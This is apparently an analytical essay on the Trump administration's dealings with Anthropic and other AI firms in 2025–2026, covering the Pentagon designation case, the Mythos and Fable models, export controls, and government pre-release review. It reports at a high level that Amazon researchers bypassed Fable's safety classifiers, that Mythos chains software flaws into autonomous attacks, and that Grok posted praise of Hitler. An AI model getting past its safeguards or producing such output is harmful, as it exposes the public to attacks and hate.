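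On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump had appointed both. Much of their reasoning depended on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. That phrase does not mention an adversary, and Katsas held that it requires no bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

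Katsas also responded to the technical evidence. He argued that even if Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon could not rely on an old one forever. He accepted that the company had good intentions. But the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

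The court also held that it was enough for Anthropic to have a chance to respond after the designation. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

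The rulings are legally compatible because they interpret different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 one. But they are hard to reconcile on the government's motive, and there is evidence for both views. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused the clause, which supports Katsas's view. It also weakens Lin's argument that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms, since Hegseth had told Amodei that it could. But a dispute over a military contract can't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. Trump and Hegseth explained those measures themselves, in posts about Anthropic's arrogance and ideology. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower action, and Lin's account fits the whole campaign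 better.

The difference matters for independence. If both rulings stand, the government cannot ban a company everywhere in retaliation for criticism, but it might be able to designate the company a security risk for refusing a contract term, however honest its reasons. CCIA, one of the trade groups that had supported Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors uncertain about what could count as a risk. Any supplier that sets limits on its software might now have to worry about being designated one.

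On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thought the panel had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court had not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He noted that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

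### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic lost its Pentagon agreement, and in September the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's tool for analysing battlefield data and identifying targets. Losing this role may matter more than losing the revenue, because Anthropic had been the first to do this work and now has no say in how the military uses the products that replaced its own.

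The wider commercial damage is harder to measure. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the evidence before Lin was only a forecast that the measures would reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions" if they took full effect. Her injunction prevented that, so the loss so far is probably well below the forecast.

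The dispute probably did not cause 1789 Capital's decision not to invest in Anthropic, although some accounts blame it. Anthropic announced that funding round on 12 February, two weeks before it refused Hegseth's terms. The company's support for regulation better explains the decision, which did little harm because Anthropic raised the full amount anyway.

### What Anthropic gained

The public reaction favoured Anthropic. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often that day as the day before. Anthropic reported record sign-ups. Some of these people were probably protesting and may have gone back to ChatGPT, and free users bring in no subscription revenue. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, so Claude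 was already climbing the charts.

There is less evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic hire. Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in early March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned that week and said the company should have thought harder about surveillance and lethal autonomy, but she did not leave to join Anthropic. These two departures are too few to show a trend. The refusal may have done more to keep Anthropic's own staff, many of whom had joined because of the commitments the Pentagon wanted it to drop.

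Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew about ninefold between October 2025 and August 2026, but it is unclear how much the refusal contributed. The company put the rate at $14 billion when it announced its February funding round, so it had already doubled in four months while the Pentagon was still using Claude. Most of the revenue comes from businesses and software developers, who had strong reasons to buy better coding tools whatever they thought of Hegseth. The Mythos announcement in April and the export controls in June also fell within the period, which makes the effect of the February refusal even harder to isolate.

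Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't show that refusing did the company little harm, either. In court, the government cited that growth to argue that the designation had not really hurt Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the most damaging measures. Anthropic faced the full set of penalties from 27 February until her injunction on 26 March, and in that time its customers were already looking for alternatives.

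## Did the Mythos models give Anthropic influence or invite control?

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after Judge Lin suspended most of the government's measures against Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not sell to the public. The model's skill at reading and changing complex software made it very good at finding the flaws that hackers exploit. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products, but some of his most senior officials now needed to talk to the company.

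### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws.

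Other models could find many of the same flaws as Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, explained that Mythos differed because it could link several flaws into a working attack and carry it out without human help. Someone with little skill could then attempt attacks that had previously required an expert.

Anthropic therefore gave the model only to defenders, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model, which Anthropic expected to happen before long.

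Bessent took charge of the administration's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also became involved. Anthropic says it worked with officials on the policy that followed during the ten weeks before 30 June, which means the work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Axios reports that the White House led the improvement in relations with the company. Anthropic engineers reportedly even helped the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the same time, the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in two courts.

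Mythos gave Anthropic access that it had not gained from a year of praise and careful wording, but it also gave officials a reason to supervise the company. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that by early May the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use the model.

### CAISI's agreements in May

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had done so since 2024, and both renegotiated their agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was the only one of the six companies without an agreement. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

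Anthropic had wanted a stronger testing body since March 2025, and it also benefited commercially when three rivals accepted a procedure it already followed. The timing suggests that Mythos helped bring them in, but there is no sign that Anthropic's lobbying did. CAISI still had no power to stop a release.

Anthropic also did not gain an ally at the head of CAISI. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was chosen as director, but officials reportedly forced Burns out within days. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements.

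### What the June order asks and forbids

The administration was by then considering an order on reviewing models before release. Trump first delayed it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Earlier drafts would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model, and the final text allows up to 30. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between officials focused on national security and officials opposed to regulation. Chatham House attributes the cut to lobbying but doesn't name the lobbyists.

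The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

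The text places the 30 days before the company gives the model to those other trusted partners, though some news reports describe them as coming before public release. For a company that releases its models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government's 30 days therefore come well before the public launch.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gave this clause prominence, but the clause protects companies less than it seems to. It stops officials from citing that section as a source of licensing power, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export control law.

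Much of the order resembles what Anthropic had requested. In March 2025 the company asked for government testing of national security risks and closer links between AI labs and intelligence agencies. The order goes further than the Action Plan on both. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which is roughly what Glasswing was doing privately.

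Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government a transparent power to block unsafe models, but the order relies on consent and a secret test. This voluntary design is closer to what OpenAI had proposed, although the order gives the main decision to the NSA rather than CAISI. Chatham House reports that three days after the order, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Any goodwill Anthropic had earned with Mythos did not persuade the administration to accept such limits.

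### Would the order have come without Anthropic?

The order was a reversal for an administration that on its first day had scrapped Biden's requirement that developers share safety test results. Mythos is the most obvious cause, but there are other possible causes.

Sacks gave up his post as AI adviser less than two weeks before the Mythos announcement. His departure removed the best-known opponent of regulation from day-to-day control and probably made it easier for Bessent and Wiles to take over, but it does less to explain why they thought there was a problem. Sacks continued to advise Trump, and the opponents of regulation were still strong enough to weaken the order.

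Public opinion may have made the order easier to sign. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) cites polls by Gallup, Pew and Johns Hopkins in which large majorities worry about AI and support regulating it. But the order is almost entirely about hacking. A White House responding mainly to voters would probably have chosen a broader order, and would have had less reason to make the central test secret.

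The rival explanation I find hardest to dismiss would be that another company was about to cause the same alarm.

OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol, previewed on 26 June, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. Officials would therefore have faced much the same problem by the summer even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

Anthropic's conduct still made a difference. The company told officials what the model could do, held back its release, and showed them how to release a dangerous model in stages, starting with trusted defenders. The order adopted that approach. Anthropic seems to have influenced procedure and probably brought the policy forward by a few months, but officials were responding more to the model than to the company's arguments.

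### From Fable's launch to its withdrawal

Access to Mythos was already causing trouble when the order came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 more organisations that would receive the model, many of them abroad, and the administration had approved it. According to a *Washington Post* account cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the firm's access when asked. Even so, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was publicly released.

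On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

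Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about it that day but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, according to Herrera and Nolan.

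On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Amodei reportedly would not withdraw Fable voluntarily. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

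### The two accounts

An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew somebody might get past the safeguards and released Fable anyway. A second source, familiar with the administration's thinking, said the company's first position on Amazon's report was that "this is not a real issue". Officials had already threatened export controls over the foreign telecommunications firm, and they thought that warning should have made Anthropic more careful.

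Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Testers, including some from the British and American governments, had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch. Anthropic said that the order contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could also identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

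Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts did not think Fable was recklessly unprotected. The complaint that Anthropic failed to "honor" the June order is also weak, because the order imposed no duties on companies and its voluntary framework did not exist yet.

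The officials' alarm is easier to understand, because Anthropic had spent two months telling them that models like this were dangerous and then asked them to accept within hours that a hole in the safeguards was minor. The company may have been right both times, but officials without the expertise to judge had little reason to trust the second message more than the first, especially from a company many of them disliked.

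### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks wrote that weekend that the administration valued the company's abilities and that the issue "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Wednesday Amodei and Trump were in the same room at the G7 summit in France, where Altman sat beside the president.

Two days later, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he no longer saw it as a national security threat (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). But the government did not let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 until a week after that, and Fable remained offline until 1 July. Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*.

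Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company also promised to tell the government quickly about serious new ways to bypass its safeguards and to share its reports on hackers before publishing them.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging such discoveries. The scale rates them by how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method permits, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. An agreed scale might have prevented the June crisis, or at least made the dispute more specific. OpenAI was not among the initial partners, which Kahn took as a sign of distrust between the companies.

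The administration had its own reasons to end the controls. It was trying to persuade other countries to build on American AI, and it had just shown that it could cut them off overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the case as a warning against relying on too few models. Dean Ball told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, that the episode showed the government's export programme was "no longer relevant" to its decision makers. Applications for that programme closed on 30 June, the day the controls ended, though that may be a coincidence. The diplomatic damage makes it harder to say how much Anthropic's concessions achieved.

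No court reviewed the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed the export laws for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days of its designation, but this time it complied and negotiated. Its best product was offline and it had a stock market listing ahead, so a quick settlement mattered more to it than a legal precedent.

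### Did OpenAI's better relations help?

GPT-5.6 is the closest comparison. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

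| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| How they intervened | Export control order with penalties | Request |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody at first, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved companies at first |
| What the company changed | New classifier and public commitments | "Many changes", unspecified |
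| Wait for the public | About 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

OpenAI had good relations with the administration, but it, like Anthropic, had to satisfy officials before the public could use its best models. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He expected the next release to go more smoothly.

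The government treated OpenAI much more gently. OpenAI had time to plan, kept some customers, and never had to withdraw a working product. Good relations probably contributed to that, but so did the timing. Officials could ask OpenAI to wait because it had not launched yet, and they had not received a report of a hole in its safeguards. OpenAI's consent was legally voluntary, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request, and it knew that an order might follow if it refused. The six-day difference in waiting time is too small, and the cases too different, to prove that good relations made the government act faster.

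OpenAI's position was weaker in one respect. A company can ask a judge whether the legal power cited in an export control order applies, but a request gives it nothing to challenge. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that critics fear a system without published criteria or appeals would let officials favour some companies over others. Ball called it an "informal" licensing regime. The White House insists that no such permission exists, so a company waiting for it has nobody to appeal to.

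The government's role in choosing customers also grew. In April Anthropic selected its own launch partners for Mythos. By late spring officials were approving the partners it wanted to add, and in June they were reviewing OpenAI's customers by name. Anthropic's trusted-partner approach remained in place, but the company no longer chose the partners alone.

### The framework that the White House kept private

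On 4 August the White House presented the review framework requested in the June order to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. The administration decided not to publish the framework, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling", as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order had allowed officials to classify the test for dangerous cyber abilities, but it did not require them to keep the rest of the process secret.

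Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the public can't download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies would submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by a group of officials from several agencies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that even the developer's own staff might have only limited access during that time.

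That last provision could matter a great deal for safety, because a company can use an unreleased model internally for months, and most proposals for regulating AI have paid little attention to such use. But a voluntary rule that outsiders cannot read is a poor substitute for the transparent statute Anthropic had asked for. On 30 June the company called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Five weeks later it agreed to a voluntary arrangement, as did the other companies at the meeting.

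Critics with very different politics objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer, who wants lighter regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more burdensome than Biden's. Trahan wanted a civilian agency to be in charge so that the public could question it.

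The framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, which spared their makers a review and might help them catch up. But some smaller labs and open-weight developers feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model.

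## What did OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI gain by staying close?

Most of the companies that accepted the White House's private review framework alongside Anthropic had been on much better terms with Trump than Anthropic had, and several had given money before he took office. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), the best record of these early gifts, puts the committee's net donations at about $240.6 million. The table shows the companies' gifts beside the terms on which each company offered its AI to federal agencies later in 2025.

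| Company | Gift to the inauguration | Offer to federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million from Altman, 13 December 2024 | ChatGPT for $1 per agency |
| Meta | $1 million, 30 December 2024 | Llama, which anyone can download free |
| Google | $1 million, 6 January 2025 | Gemini for 47 cents per agency |
| Microsoft | $500,000 on 13 January 2025 and $250,000 on 28 January | Copilot free for a year to many existing customers |
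| xAI | Musk had spent over $250 million on the 2024 election | Grok for 42 cents per agency |
| Anthropic | $50,000, 8 January 2025 | Claude for $1 |

Kahn writes that Zuckerberg gave $1 million personally, but the filing lists Meta as the donor. Microsoft had announced a $1 million donation, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations and Billionaires Funnel Millions Into Trump Inauguration Committee*. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump’s Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Microsoft later told Congress it had given more than the committee had disclosed.

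Anthropic donated to Trump's inauguration, which is surprising because Amodei's leaked message of March 2026 gave "we haven't donated to Trump" as one reason the administration disliked the company. As far as anyone has shown, his statement is true of Trump's campaign and political fund.

The gifts don't explain the federal deals, since Anthropic got nearly the same terms as companies that gave 20 times as much. All six companies offered their products for almost nothing, hoping to sell more later.

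### OpenAI

On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day in office, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Altman told Trump that the companies could not have done it without him. But the money was private, and builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024. Trump offered to use emergency powers to help with electricity. The announcement gave OpenAI the president's public backing and let Trump take credit for an enormous investment.

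That backing mattered because Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and was suing it, now had a White House post. Musk said at once that Stargate's partners did not have the money, and Trump dismissed this as a personal grudge. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which needed American permission to import advanced chips. Musk reportedly tried to hold up the deal unless it included xAI, but failed. Protection from a rival inside the government may be the clearest benefit OpenAI got from good relations with the administration.

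Altman gave his own money to Trump's inauguration and said at the time that Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI". Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a larger sum, $25 million, to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. The Independent found that each gave half on the same day. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future. Brockman's largest federal donation before that was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. When NOTUS asked about the gifts, OpenAI pointed to a post in which Brockman said the country had to work closely with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs".

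The Brockmans supplied almost a quarter of the $102 million that MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025, a total reported in Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Kahn called Brockman the fund's largest single donor, but the company behind Crypto.com had given it $30 million by early 2026, so Kahn's description is right only if it leaves out companies or if Brockman gave again before June. Gifts of $1 million or more made up 96% of the fund's income in 2025, so even after giving $25 million, the Brockmans were competing with many other large donors for Trump's gratitude.

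Chris Lehane, who made OpenAI's requests, came from Democratic politics, but he had since helped the cryptocurrency and technology industries fight regulation, which Kahn writes won him admirers in Trump's circle. His requests for the Action Plan included relief from state laws. In October 2025 he also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees.

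Early in 2026 the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced that the federal government intended to regulate prediction markets and shut out the states, which NOTUS describes as a massive win for Crypto.com, another donor. OpenAI, whose president had given nearly as much as Crypto.com, also wanted federal rules to displace state ones. But no agency could do the same for AI, so OpenAI needed Congress, where Trump's goodwill was not enough. NOTUS does not show that Crypto.com's donation caused the commission's decision. Even so, a donor is more likely to get something that one friendly official can grant than something that requires an act of Congress.

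OpenAI's largest commercial gain from the government was probably its contract for the Pentagon's classified networks, which it won after Anthropic refused the terms. The donation came five months before the contract, but willingness to sign explains both OpenAI's contract and the similar work that xAI and Google got.

### Google

In September 2025 Google paid $24.5 million, far more than its inauguration gift, to settle a lawsuit by Trump. He had sued YouTube, which Google owns, for suspending his account after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Of the settlement, $22 million went towards the new White House ballroom, and the White House also lists Google among the ballroom's donors. Meta and Musk's social network X had already settled similar suits, for $25 million and about $10 million. Many lawyers thought Trump's case was weak because the First Amendment restricts governments,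 not private websites. If they were right, most of the money was for staying on good terms with the president.

In February 2025 Google also removed a promise from its AI principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The company argued that democracies should lead in AI and work together on national security. It had been moving back towards military work for years, so the new administration may only have made the change easier. Gemini became the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, and the classified agreement followed in April 2026. This work is a commercial gain, but Google gave up one of its own safety limits before it could take it on.

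Google most needed relief from the government in two antitrust cases, but it got little. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* noted that courts had accepted the Justice Department's arguments that Google held illegal monopolies in search and digital advertising. In the search case, Trump's Justice Department kept up the Biden administration's demand that Google sell its Chrome browser. On 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale. Two days later, at the White House dinner for technology executives, Trump congratulated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who thanked the administration for a constructive dialogue.

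That exchange isn't evidence of a favour, because the judge had ruled against the administration's request and the Justice Department then appealed. By October 2026 both sides had appeals before the D.C. Circuit and wanted a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The department let Google buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion, but no public evidence links that approval to Google's gifts.

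Google complained in its March 2025 submission that officials worried too much about risk. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Google agreed to let CAISI test its models, but by then officials already wanted such tests.

### Microsoft

Microsoft gave less to the inauguration than the other large companies and said less about Trump, though the White House also lists it as a ballroom donor. It wanted a better electricity grid, quicker permits and fewer limits on chip exports. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed it to send advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. The licences were valuable to Microsoft, which was building data centres there, but they also fitted Trump's own plans for the Gulf, so he already wanted to grant them.

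Microsoft was also the only one of the five to disagree with the administration repeatedly without publicly falling out with it. In April 2025 it moved some legal work from Simpson Thacher, a firm that had settled with Trump, to Jenner & Block, which was suing his administration. It reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. In September 2025 Trump demanded that Microsoft fire Lisa Monaco, its president of global affairs and formerly Biden's deputy attorney general, but the company kept her. In March 2026 it asked a federal judge to pause the Pentagon's action against Anthropic.

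Microsoft is not known to have been punished for any of this. The FTC continued a broad antitrust investigation of the company, but it had opened that investigation in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Microsoft's experience counts against the view that only flattery kept companies safe. It may have escaped punishment because it never refused the government a product and because so many agencies depend on its software. It also chose its disagreements carefully. Its brief for Anthropic defended a supplier's right to fair treatment, which any contractor could support.

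None of these disputes concerned catastrophic risk. Microsoft, like Google, accepted CAISI testing in May 2026, and there is no public sign that it had pressed the administration to require such testing.

### Meta

Meta had the most to repair. It had suspended Trump's accounts in 2021, and he had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison. In January 2025 the company made four changes within a month:

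- It promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had worked for George W. Bush, to run its global affairs.
- It put Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship and a friend of Trump, on its board.
- It ended its American fact-checking programme, which conservatives disliked, in favour of notes written by users.
- It paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit.

Dina Powell McCormick, the former Trump adviser, joined Meta's board that April and became president of the company in January 2026. White had no background in AI, but Kaplan and Powell McCormick had more obvious qualifications, so their politics may not have been the only reason Meta chose them. Meta also donated to the ballroom.

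Zuckerberg's main request was for the government to end its antitrust suit against Meta, and he reportedly lobbied Trump in person to settle. The FTC had brought the case in December 2020, during Trump's first term, arguing that Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competing with them. The trial began in April 2025 despite Meta's efforts.

Meta owes its antitrust victory to a judge, and the government is still trying to reverse it. After a trial in the FTC's suit, Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that Meta does not hold a monopoly in social networking, because it competes with YouTube and TikTok. The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal, as ClickOnDetroit's *FTC says it will appeal Meta antitrust decision* (2026) reported. In October it was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust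 Case Against Meta* (2026). Kahn, writing in June 2026 after Meta had won at trial, described the suit as "currently underway" and mistakenly attributed it to the Justice Department.

The FTC's appeal is better evidence about Meta's influence than the trial is. An antitrust analyst quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* thought the odds were so poor that he would be surprised if the agency appealed. The administration could therefore have dropped the case quietly and blamed the judge, with almost no downside. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta and the FTC were also still arguing in November 2026 over who supervises a $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020.

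Meta did better abroad. Zuckerberg had asked Trump to defend American technology companies against foreign regulators, and in June 2025 Canada withdrew a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Meta deserves only part of the credit, because Google and Amazon would have paid the tax too and Trump had opposed such taxes since his first term. The AI Action Plan also gave Meta the support for open-weight models that it wanted.

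Meta did not use its position to ask for safety rules. In May 2026 it still had no testing agreement with CAISI.

### xAI

Musk gave far more than the other leaders, and from January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and contracts. Of the five companies' leaders, he had been warning about AI the longest. In 2023 he signed a call to pause training of the largest models, and in 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed.

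Elon Musk was better placed than any previous AI company leader to ask a president for safety policy, but there is no public evidence that he did. The administration scrapped Biden's safety reporting requirement on its first day. The federal job cuts that Musk championed then threatened the AI Safety Institute, which he is not reported to have defended.

In June 2025 Elon Musk, xAI's founder, fell out with Trump over the budget bill. Musk accused the president of appearing in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. The quarrel was far nastier than any Trump had with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, yet in July the Pentagon gave xAI the same agreement as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agreement came within a week of xAI's chatbot, Grok, praising Hitler in public posts.

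By November Musk was back at a White House dinner. NOTUS counted over $65 million in federal political donations from him in 2025, the largest publicly reported total from any one person. The government-wide Grok deal had come in September, and in February 2026 xAI accepted terms allowing any lawful use of its technology on classified systems. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that month.

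The quarrel probably did so little damage because the government relies on SpaceX's rockets and satellites and has few alternatives to them. Musk could insult the president and keep his contracts for reasons unrelated to xAI's models or their safety. The Pentagon also relied on Claude, but three other companies were ready to replace it.

### What did closeness protect against?

Kahn thinks flattery, donations and politically useful hires "largely kept" the big technology companies from becoming government targets, though Trump reportedly mocked some of their leaders in private for fawning. None of the five has faced anything like the ban, security designation and export order imposed on Anthropic, but none of them refused the Pentagon either. Microsoft's disagreements and Musk's quarrel suggest that a company could survive a lot of friction if it kept supplying the government or was hard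 to replace.

Closeness gave much less protection from law enforcement. On 11 September 2025, a week after Altman, Zuckerberg and Pichai dined with Trump, the FTC demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI were on the list, as Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported, and Anthropic was not. The obvious reason is that Anthropic has fewer young users. Still, an agency that was rewarding friends and punishing enemies would have been unlikely to start with those four companies.

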